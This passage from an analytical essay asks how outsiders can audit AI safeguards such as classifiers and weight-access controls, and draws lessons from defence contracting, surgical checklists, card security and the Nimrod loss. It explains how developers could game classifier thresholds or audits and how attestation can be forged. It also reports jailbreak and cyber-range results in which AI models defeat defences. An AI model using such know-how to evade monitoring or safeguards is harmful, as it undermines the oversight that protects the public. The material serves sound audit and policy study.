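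After these checks, an auditor can be confident that the control exists and fairly confident that staff follow it, but can be confident about its coverage only for what the inventory lists. The checks don't establish whether the control makes theft less likely.

### The same checks on a classifier

A classifier that screens requests to a model is even easier to find than an approval rule. Anyone with an account can send an obviously forbidden question and see whether the system blocks it, although an outsider may not be able to tell whether the classifier blocked it or the model refused. An auditor can find out by inspecting the running software. In the summary of its version 2.2 policy, Anthropic listed "automated detection mechanisms" among its baseline protections, and almost any working classifier would fit that phrase.

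A typical classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks messages that score above a threshold set by the developer. A low threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones, such as questions from chemistry students and their teachers. A developer who raises it from 0.5 to 0.95 will receive fewer complaints and stop fewer attacks, and can still truthfully report that the classifier is running. Users see only whether a message got through. An auditor can read the current threshold but should also ask for its history, because the developer could lower it for the audit.

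Checking a classifier's coverage raises the same problem as checking the copies of the weights. Requests may reach a model through the consumer app, the interface that programmers use, cloud resellers, large customers with special terms, or the developer's own staff. They may be in Welsh or inside a photograph. The auditor can compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier scored. A 2 percent difference might come from a technical fault spread evenly over all traffic, or from one important customer whose requests nobody screens.

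The hardest failures to count are the dangerous requests that a classifier misses, because they are rare and nothing marks them. By contrast, an auditor can read a log of accesses to the weights and see whether a second person approved. If one request in a million is dangerous and the classifier misses half of those, a random sample of 10,000 requests that got past it has about a 0.5 percent chance of containing even one miss. Sampling real traffic is impractical at that rate, so the auditor has to write dangerous requests and see how many the classifier stops.

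The sampling formula works here as well. If the classifier stops 59 out of 59 test requests, it probably misses fewer than 5 percent of requests like those. But an attacker can try many times. If the classifier misses 5 percent and each attempt is independent, he has a better than even chance of succeeding by the fourteenth try and about a 95 percent chance by the fifty-ninth. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may ban him long before then. He can also write requests unlike any the auditor thought of, so the miss rate measured on the auditor's requests could be far too low.

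### Proving that a program ran

Some of these checks depend on the auditor seeing the real system on the day of the visit. Engineers are working on ways for a computer to produce evidence of what it ran, which an outsider could check remotely at any time.

Hardware attestation relies on a protected area that chip makers such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia build into some of their processors. When the chip loads a program, it computes a fingerprint, a short string that would change if anyone altered even one character of the program. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key it has held since manufacture. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with that of a program an auditor has already examined. If both checks pass, a genuine chip loaded the audited program.

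Cryptographic proof of computation gives a similar result without requiring trust in the chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the classifier, including its weights and threshold. For each request, it then produces a short mathematical proof that the verdict came from running exactly that classifier on exactly that input. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the classifier. The obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computation than running the classifier. By 2025 researchers had produced such proofs for small language models, but far too slowly for a commercial service. A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it guards, so it is a more plausible first use.

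Both techniques could reveal whether a developer had raised a classifier's threshold after an audit. If the threshold is part of the program that the developer fingerprinted, raising it would mean the fingerprint no longer matched. Users could also receive a receipt with each answer, showing that the approved classifier had screened the request. For model weights, a company could show that the server holding them runs software that releases them only to two approved keys.

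An outsider can learn from these checks that a stated program ran, but not whether it is effective, since even a weak classifier can have a valid proof that it ran. The server in the weights example can check that two keys approved a request, but one person may hold both keys, or the second may belong to someone who approves everything. The evidence also covers only the machines that supply it. A developer could attest to every server in one data centre and run an unprotected copy of the model in another. Receipts help little with this, because a user who wants to avoid screening has no reason to report missing receipts.

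The chips have weaknesses too. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server uses inexpensive equipment to read the traffic between its processor and its memory. The attacker can extract the keys that sign attestations and use them to forge attestations. This is a remote worry for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but a more serious one in an audit, because the developer or its cloud provider has physical access to the servers and is also the party whose honesty the auditor is checking. An auditor could respond by sealing the machines or installing cameras, but would have to go back to the building to do so.

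### What the public can see

Members of the public have none of these tools. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies show the public. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration, including one to protect the weights of their unreleased and proprietary models. Wang and colleagues used the commitments' own words to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, Apple lowest with 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

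Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. It had three indicators, and only five companies met any of them, according to the study's text.

| Company | Security practices for weights | Insider threat detection | Access limited to relevant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
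| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Eleven others | No | No | No |

The study's average is 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results, both very low. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists it among the eleven companies that scored zero, but a results table gives it full marks.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept its promise without showing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Some of the zeros make little sense as judgements on security. Google runs one of the largest computing networks in the world, and it is hard to believe that it had no security practices for its model weights. Amazon received a zero for insider threat detection because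 nothing public was specific to its Nova models, though a company-wide programme may have covered them. Several of the eleven companies hardly develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its best-known ones.

A zero doesn't show whether the security was good, because a company with excellent protections that discloses nothing would receive the same score as a company with no protections. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of a security system would help attackers. But they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harming themselves. For example, a developer could publish how many times staff used the emergency override in the past year, which would inform outsiders without helping a thief much.

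The points that companies did earn are not much better as evidence. Anthropic received its point for security practices partly because, according to the study's summary, it had written that it "is implementing two-party controls". This shows that the company had announced the measure, but an auditor could quickly learn much more. Its zero for limiting access is debatable, since its 2023 policy promised to restrict the weights to staff whose jobs required them. That promise doesn't prove that Anthropic restricted access, but the study accepted the same policy as evidence that the company had an insider risk programme. Two researchers scored each item independently and at first agreed on 76 percent of the items. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments and uneven documentation.

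High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies scored 100 percent on watermarking, which means marking audio and images as AI-generated, but many received the points by default because they made no audio or image models. Salesforce, a business software company, claimed credit for its programme of paying people who report security flaws. Wang and colleagues refused the credit because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. An outsider can sometimes see that a company has not said whether a safeguard covers its AI systems, but cannot find out whether it does.

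Wang and colleagues recommend that governments state in future commitments the goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that companies publish a report on each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. This would suit named safeguards well, because the evidence to ask for is fairly clear. The public would still have to rely on the companies' own reports.

### Defence contractors who checked themselves

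US defence contracting offers a decade of experience with that kind of reliance. About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense, and many hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. The department requires these contractors to meet 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a document published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Examples include keeping access logs and asking for more than a password at login. For years, the department mostly took the contractors' word that they had met the requirements.

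In 2019 the department's Inspector General reported that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it simplified in 2024. CMMC was meant to verify that contractors met the requirements, which it hardly changed for most of them. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), contractors would at first assess themselves, then accredited private assessors would certify many of those with sensitive information, and finally the department's own assessors would examine those with the most sensitive material.

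Large-scale private certification was due to begin on 10 November 2026. On 13 July the department, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), suspended that phase, set up a task force to reform the programme, and went back to self-assessments with some government-led checks. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, but contracting officers were told in a September memo to remove the requirement for outside assessment. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

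Cost was the main reason for the suspension. In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses. The law firm Troutman (2026) cites estimates from the Small Business Administration, the government agency for small firms, that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessor and $388,600 if it can assess itself. The agency welcomed the suspension, so it was not a neutral source. But even by its figures, a firm that assesses itself still pays about two thirds as much. Much of the expense is presumably for putting the controls in place and documenting them, which contractors were already supposed to be doing.

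GAO also found that the department had not documented how it would cope with a shortage of private assessors. Officials said that leaders could issue waivers, and GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying compliance. Finding enough assessors would be easier for frontier AI, since a dozen or so rich companies need far fewer of them than 200,000 contractors do and can afford to pay them. But AI developers lack the agreed list of requirements that contractors have.

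Davies also wanted the programme to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Brundage and colleagues have the same worry about AI audits. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that witnesses told Congress the government marks its sensitive information so inconsistently that firms secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. Even precise controls are hard to apply or audit when nobody is sure what they are supposed to protect. An AI developer whose policy does not define which files count as weights would create the same problem for its auditor.

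Self-assessment carries some legal risk. On 3 November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and a related company, which make aerospace equipment. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government accused them of claiming payment while knowing that they had not met their security obligations. The alleged failures included missing controls, missing security plans and inaccurate self-assessments. The government did not allege any theft. It could bring the case because the contracts required specific things and it could show that they were missing. The alleged failures lasted from January 2018 to October 2024, so the customer apparently paid for almost seven years for protections that it did not have.

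## Do required measures turn into box-ticking?

In the ILC Dover case, the government alleged that controls named in the contracts were missing. Box-ticking is harder to catch because the required measure is in place and an honest inspector confirms it, but the harm that prompted the rule is about as likely as before. People who prefer outcome standards often treat this as the main objection to lists of safeguards. Several fields have had mandatory lists for years, so there is evidence on how often box-ticking happens.

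### How a safeguard becomes a formality

Suppose a law requires AI developers to hire outsiders to red-team every model before its release. The developer's lawyers first work out what the law covers. "Release" probably excludes a model that only employees use, and an old model with new tools attached may not count as a new one. That reading may be sound, but the systems it leaves out can still cause the same harm. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component in isolation and treats the result as enough to judge the whole organisation's risk.

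Managers buy the cheapest test that complies. If the law sets no minimum for the test's length or the testers' skill, three days of testing by the lowest bidder complies just as fully as three months by the best team. A manager who wants the longer test has to justify the cost to colleagues who know that the law does not require it.

Over time, effort moves towards whatever the inspector checks. Staff prepare for each test by fixing the weaknesses that the last testers found, and have less time to watch how real users misuse the model. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties, strong rewards for those duties draw effort away from the rest. By the same reasoning, a heavy penalty for skipping a safety test could make a company less safe if the test does less for safety than the work it displaces.

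The list of required measures also becomes outdated. A law written for chatbots might require testers to type in dangerous questions, while a company's newer models operate other software for hours at a time. Legislators may take years to amend the law, and the company has little reason to tell them it is out of date.

Box-ticking can happen without anyone lying. If it is common, we would expect nearly perfect compliance figures alongside little change in the harm. Canadian hospitals have reported very similar figures.

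### A checklist in eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list based on World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. The operating team stops to confirm the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They check, for example, that they have the right patient, that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that no sponge or needle is missing. Before the first cut, everyone also gives their name and role.

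The study covered hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers recorded what happened to 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist, and then followed another 3,955. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

It is less clear how much of this came from the items on the list. The researchers measured six of the safety steps, and staff completed all six for 34.2 percent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7 percent afterwards. The hospital with the largest improvement cut its complications from 21.4 to 5.5 percent. Its staff never completed all six steps for any patient in either period, but the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8 to 96.2 percent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Better use of antibiotics probably explains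 much of that hospital's improvement.

Another hospital was already completing all six steps for 94 percent of patients, and this hardly changed. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The new team briefings may have helped, or the fall may have been partly chance. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the results held whether or not an observer was in the room, but acknowledge that this effect is hard to separate from other effects.

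Each hospital also had a local project leader, backing from its administration, training materials and a visit from the main researchers. The researchers told each hospital where its practice was deficient, and hospitals could adjust the checklist to fit their own routines.

### The same idea in 101 hospitals

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared operations during three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Of the 101 hospitals, 37 adopted one in April 2010. Hospitals typically had a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who determined whether the team had completed the checklist. Hospitals reported 92 percent compliance for April to June 2010 and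 at least 98 percent after that.

| | Eight-hospital pilot | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Source of complication figures | Trained data collectors who followed patients | Administrative health records |
| Compliance | All six measured steps for 56.7% of patients | At least 98% of operations, reported by hospitals |

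The fall in deaths in Ontario was too small to rule out chance, and complications hardly changed. The two compliance figures measure different things, but it is odd that hospitals reporting near-perfect use of a checklist benefited so much less than hospitals that clearly struggled to use theirs.

### Why did Ontario see so little?

Box-ticking is the obvious explanation. The surgeon Lucian Leape took this view in an editorial that accompanied the study, and the title of an article in The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, summarises his position. Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there fell by 77 percent for patients whose teams completed the list, but did not fall for patients whose teams completed part of it or none. Much of that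 difference is probably due to selection, since a team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to finish a checklist.

By a rough calculation, the Ontario result is compatible with a very effective checklist that few teams used properly. The pilot cut deaths by about 47 percent. If Ontario's teams had, in 39 percent of operations, used the checklist as well as the pilot hospitals did, and ignored it in the rest, deaths would have fallen by about 18 percent, which is just within the study's margin of error. Urbach and colleagues measured a fall of about 8 percent, which would correspond to proper use in fewer than one operation in five.

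They fit equally well with the possibility that most teams used the checklist but it was less effective than the pilot suggested. Urbach and colleagues point out that the pilot had no control group, and that hospitals which see an improvement are more likely to publish than those which don't. Other results have been mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training and coaching in which deaths did not fall, although infections after bowel surgery roughly halved. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. The following year, a Norwegian team published a randomised trial at two hospitals that found a large fall in complications.

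Some of Ontario's figures are evidence against the simplest explanation, that reluctant hospitals merely ticked the boxes. If they had, the hospitals that adopted the checklist early should have done better than the rest. Urbach and colleagues found no such difference, though the date of adoption is only a crude sign of enthusiasm. The ministry did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special programme of some kind to introduce the checklist.

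The study may also have missed a real improvement. Its margin of error for deaths runs from a 20 percent fall in the odds to a 3 percent rise. If the measured difference was real, it means about 60 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth the few minutes a checklist takes. Urbach and colleagues concede that administrative records are a poor way to count complications. In a Longwoods article, supporters of the checklist objected to the study's method and conclusions and worried that the study would harm patients. One of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals adopt the checklist, so he was not neutral, but he was right that failing to find a significant effect does not prove the checklist was ineffective.

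The margin of error does rule out a province-wide fall in deaths close to the halving seen in the pilot. The reported compliance figures did not reveal this shortfall. Anyone who looked up a local hospital in 2013 would almost certainly have found a score of 99 or 100 percent, which did not show whether the surgeons were listening when the nurse read out the checklist.

### Certified and breached

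Credit-card companies introduced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. It requires any business that handles card data to have measures such as firewalls, encryption, access controls and regular testing. Large merchants hire an accredited assessor each year, while many smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire, as the US defence contractors did.

Target, an American retail chain, said it had passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, criminals got into its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They reached the tills and took data from about 40 million payment cards. Target's monitoring software raised alarms, but its staff did not act on them in time.

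The case shows two of the weaknesses in the red-teaming example. The standard applies mainly to systems that handle card data and systems connected to them, so a merchant can make its assessment much cheaper by separating those systems from the rest of its network. But the separation has to work, and at Target the thieves got through it. The monitoring software was installed and running. An assessor can confirm that in September, but can't predict how tired staff will respond to one alarm among thousands in late November.

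The standard did change in response to changing threats. A version published in the month the theft began required merchants who rely on such separation to have testers try to break through it. Merchants had until the middle of 2015 to comply, which is fairly quick for an industry rule but was too late to help Target.

Defenders of the standard argue that companies get breached because they stop complying. Verizon, which both assesses merchants and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant when they were breached. But it also reported that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment. This weakens the defenders' argument, because most companies would have failed a surprise inspection whether or not they had been breached.

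The high lapse rate does not fully explain why all ten breached companies had lapsed. If 71 percent of companies had lapsed and lapsing made no difference to security, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that all ten had lapsed. Compliance may therefore provide some protection. However, investigators look much harder at a company after a theft, when they know how the thief got in, than an assessor does on a routine visit, so they will nearly always find a requirement the company had failed to meet. A defender of the requirements can then say that no compliant company has ever suffered a breach, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove him wrong.

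An outsider reading a merchant's compliance report learns that an assessor, usually chosen and paid by the merchant, found the required measures on the systems in scope during the visit. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could also become a "checkbox exercise". They propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and want auditors to set their own criteria rather than approve ones the company has picked. These proposals would make it harder for a company to narrow the scope or buy the cheapest version of a required measure, but they wouldn't stop staff from ignoring an alarm after the audit.

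### Which controls go with fewer incidents?

A single breach can't show whether a list works in general. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. Each study had to use data from real systems facing real attackers and link security controls to an outcome that matters to an organisation, such as an insurance claim. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 results. Because the studies measured things differently, they compared how the controls ranked within each study.

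Reducing the "attack surface", the parts of a network that an attacker can reach, ranked first most consistently. This includes closing unused connections and switching off unneeded features. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that used these hardening techniques were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next best control. Installing security updates quickly ranked second. The insurer Coalition found that customers running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.

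Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, is a harder case for anyone drafting a list of required measures. Microsoft's data suggest that it cuts the risk of a break-in to an individual account by 99 percent. Yet when Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that it loses effectiveness when companies roll it out inconsistently. Marsh's clients may also have been large firms facing more skilled attackers. In either case, asking only whether a company has the control leaves out most of what matters.

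AI developers have met the same problem. In 2026 some test environments that developers had declared isolated turned out to be misconfigured.

Woods and Seymour conclude from evidence of this kind that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has it. They therefore think that mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk, and that governments should help organisations run their controls well. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because they searched for studies of controls, not of laws requiring them. Their top two results are also fairly easy to turn into precise rules. For example, Marsh found fewer claims among organisations that fixed serious flaws within seven days, and an auditor could use records to test whether an organisation met that deadline.

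The data can't settle whether such a rule would help, because careful companies do many things well at once. Among victims of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, 69 percent of companies with multi-factor authentication paid, compared with 81 percent of those without. A login check does nothing to restore locked files, so the difference probably arises because companies that use one are better run in other ways. A company that the law forces to patch quickly may not pick up the other good habits of companies that chose to. Both researchers are affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer that supplied some of the evidence, although their advice against mandates does not obviously serve its interests.

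### What a list is still good for

None of this evidence suggests that lists are useless, and defenders of prescribed measures have three good replies.

A required list sets a minimum standard. Before the surgical checklist was introduced, none of the eight pilot hospitals held formal team briefings. At the hospital that later improved most, staff in 370 cases never confirmed the patient's identity and operation aloud or recorded a completed sponge count. Even a poorly followed rule would probably have been better than none. A minimum matters less to an organisation already well above it, where the main risk is that the list diverts effort. Whether a mandate does more good than harm therefore depends partly on how many organisations start below the minimum.

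A list also makes omissions visible. Haynes and colleagues designed the checklist so that the whole team would know whether each step had been done, which gives a nurse a reason to interrupt a surgeon. Outsiders benefit too when they can see the evidence, as the government could in the ILC Dover case, but they gain little when the only evidence comes from the organisation itself, as in Ontario.

Lists of required measures help most where practice is settled. Surgeons had decades of trials showing that antibiotics shortly before the first cut prevent infections, so requiring them carried little risk of locking in a mistake. Insurers can likewise compare thousands of claims with the controls their customers had in place. AI developers have no comparable record for classifiers or for limits on access to model weights. A law that required one classifier design today could force companies to keep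 using it long after they had found something better. Schuett and colleagues accordingly suggest that the right level of detail may differ between requirements.

How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends partly on how it is written. Woods and Seymour praise the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a US government list of software flaws that attackers are already using. Only about 5 percent of known flaws are ever exploited, so the list helps busy staff decide what to fix first. Woods and Seymour cite it as a way of supporting companies rather than compelling them. But in 2021 the US government also ordered its civilian agencies to fix every flaw on the list by a set date. When attackers moved on to new flaws, officials could add those to the catalogue without changing the order. An AI rule could work similarly, for instance by requiring classifiers to stop a set of attacks that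 a regulator keeps up to date. A company could still train its classifier on those attacks and neglect others, so the regulator would have to keep some of them secret.

### Box-ticking without a list

There is good evidence that outcome rules can also turn into box-ticking, which weakens the objection to lists. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 service personnel on board died. The British government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) directed much of his criticism at the aircraft's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people who write one must show a result and are not given a list of parts to fit.

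BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he says the work became essentially a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

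This happened in the same way as in the red-teaming example, although no rule had told the people writing the document which measures to adopt. They treated the document as the goal and, by Haddon-Cave's account, rushed and cut corners. An advocate of outcome standards could reply that the ministry never enforced an outcome, since it accepted a document in place of a safe aircraft. That is fair, but it is hard to see what else the ministry could have inspected between accidents. An aircraft with a dormant fire risk can fly for decades without catching fire, so this one's record looked excellent until it was lost.

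A safety case can go further than a checklist because the people writing it have to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, but this works only if they want to find them. In the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards it had identified marked "Open" and another 30 percent "Unclassified". A crude rule against approving any safety case with open hazards would have blocked it, and an outsider who knew nothing about aircraft could have enforced that rule by counting the open hazards.

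## Can a safety outcome be measured at all?

An official can check an aircraft's paperwork by counting the hazards still listed as open, but it is harder to check whether the aircraft is safe, because a protection that works looks the same from outside as one that nobody has needed yet. An auditor can find an access log or a classifier at any time, but a catastrophe that a safeguard prevented leaves nothing to inspect. To enforce an outcome standard, outsiders need either a way to measure the outcome before any harm occurs or a prediction they have reason to trust.

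### Measuring a smokestack and predicting a fire

Many participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe agreed that performance standards work well where a regulator can measure and verify actual performance. At a factory smokestack, for example, a monitor records emissions continuously, and the regulator compares the readings with the limit. But most operators never have a reactor accident or a tanker spill, so the regulator has to predict performance instead of measuring it, often with a computer simulation.

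Such a prediction requires a lot of judgement. To show that a new building is safe in a fire, an engineer has to assume where the fire starts and how it spreads, decide what temperature people can tolerate, and guess how they will react to the alarm. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, reports that the American code for this kind of design specifies eight fire scenarios. A building can pass all eight and still be unsafe in a fire that none of them covers. The prediction also stops applying if the owner turns the building from an office into a warehouse.

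One workshop participant worried that this would lead to "legitimate self-delusion". Without lying, a firm might present or interpret its model so that its plans seem to perform well, when a disinterested person would find problems. Other participants added that few people can follow a complex model, so officials may accept the firm's own analysis too readily.

Several participants nevertheless defended prediction, because officials have to make decisions under uncertainty anyway and a formal risk assessment at least makes them do so systematically. Similarly, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, ask AI companies to publish numerical estimates of the risk they are creating, even if the numbers are guesses. They consider disaster the most likely result of building superintelligent AI. Critics can dispute a guess more easily than an adjective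 such as "acceptable". But somebody must then decide how much risk to allow, and in a survey May cites of American officials who help write building codes, only 20 percent were comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life.

Regulators can also track something that happens more often than the disaster. A nuclear plant's unplanned shutdowns are not dangerous in themselves, but a plant that has many of them may have safety problems. Such an indicator works only if the regulator knows how it relates to the harm. When May was writing, the US Department of Agriculture could enforce a limit on Salmonella in meat because rigorous studies supported one. It lacked comparable data for E. coli, so its inspectors checked that plants ran the tests but did not enforce a limit. AI regulators mostly face the same problem as with E. coli, since no one has established how a given test score relates to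 the chance of a catastrophe.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A wrong prediction can go unnoticed for years. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders choose how to meet them. Local councils approved buildings, but an owner could hire a private certifier instead, and the council had to accept the certificate. The Act specified no inspections during construction.

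Builders used this freedom to adopt cheaper wall coverings, including panels and synthetic stucco. Councils and certifiers then had to judge whether an unfamiliar wall would keep out rain for decades. According to May, they lacked the ability to do this and had little guidance. Developers could also choose a lenient council or certifier, which lowered approval standards further.

Damp began to appear in the mid-1990s but became a national crisis only in 2002 and 2003. Reports at the time suggested that it affected up to 18,000 homes, though nobody knew the true number. Several large builders went into receivership, and insurers stopped covering the certifiers. Before the crisis, a family with a valid certificate and a dry living room had good reason to think their house met the standard.

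May does not blame the outcome standard itself. Similar walls failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes, so a list of approved methods would probably not have prevented the leaks. But Vancouver stopped builders from building walls this way until Canada had updated its code, and May thinks New Zealand's old rules would very likely have exposed the problem before it became a crisis. New Zealand's two inquiries still supported the performance-based approach. One of them found that the code gave too little detail on keeping out moisture, so the standard was badly specified as well as hard to check.

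Leaks do at least become visible in the end, whereas a theft of model weights may never come to light.

### Stand-ins for a safe model

An AI developer cannot test its safeguards by waiting to see whether somebody builds a weapon, so it relies on proxies, which are results it can observe now and that should change with the risk.

One common safety measure is the refusal rate, the share of dangerous test requests that a model declines. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, a large improvement over 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show how often Astra helps real criminals, because OpenAI chose the test requests and its classifiers may stop some of what the model fails to refuse. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent, so the refusal rate also means little unless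 the developer reports how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, applies two concepts from social science to safety tests. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. A refusal rate can be quite reliable, because two testers using the same requests and scoring rules should get similar numbers. Its validity is more doubtful, since real users may send requests very different from those in the test.

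The time skilled red-teamers need to defeat the protections is probably a better stand-in, because most attackers have limited time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs such tests with leading developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of dangerous request, in every system they had tried. But the effort required had increased greatly. In two tests on biological misuse, of systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system and more than 7 hours to defeat the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

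These gains were uneven. Some recent systems were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and a model with strong protection on biology was often much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models were hardly any better at resisting attack. A measure in expert hours also goes out of date as attackers' tools improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could make expert hours a poor guide to the effort an attacker needs.

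A third approach is to test the defences with a simulated attacker, which suits a promise that nobody can steal the weights. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes such a test on the simulated network of a fictional research company. The test covered ordinary network defences, not an AI safeguard. AISI gave AI models access to the network and told them to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

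AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With the same defences, the network would have passed a test that used only GPT-5.6 Sol and failed one that used either newer model.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer claims that its classifier misses fewer than one dangerous request in 10,000. To support the claim with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a miss. If the classifier misses one request, the tester needs roughly 47,400 trials in total.

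A program can send 30,000 requests in an afternoon, but the requests also have to be independent. A tester who writes 300 questions and rewords each a hundred times has something closer to 300 trials, which supports a claimed failure rate of about 1 percent. Judging all 30,000 answers by hand would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each, so testers usually have another model grade them. If that model overlooks half of the dangerous answers, the tester needs twice as many trials to support the same claim.

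*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a research nonprofit, reports results that show how far a clean record can be trusted. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and experts guided the other 500. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons.

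| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

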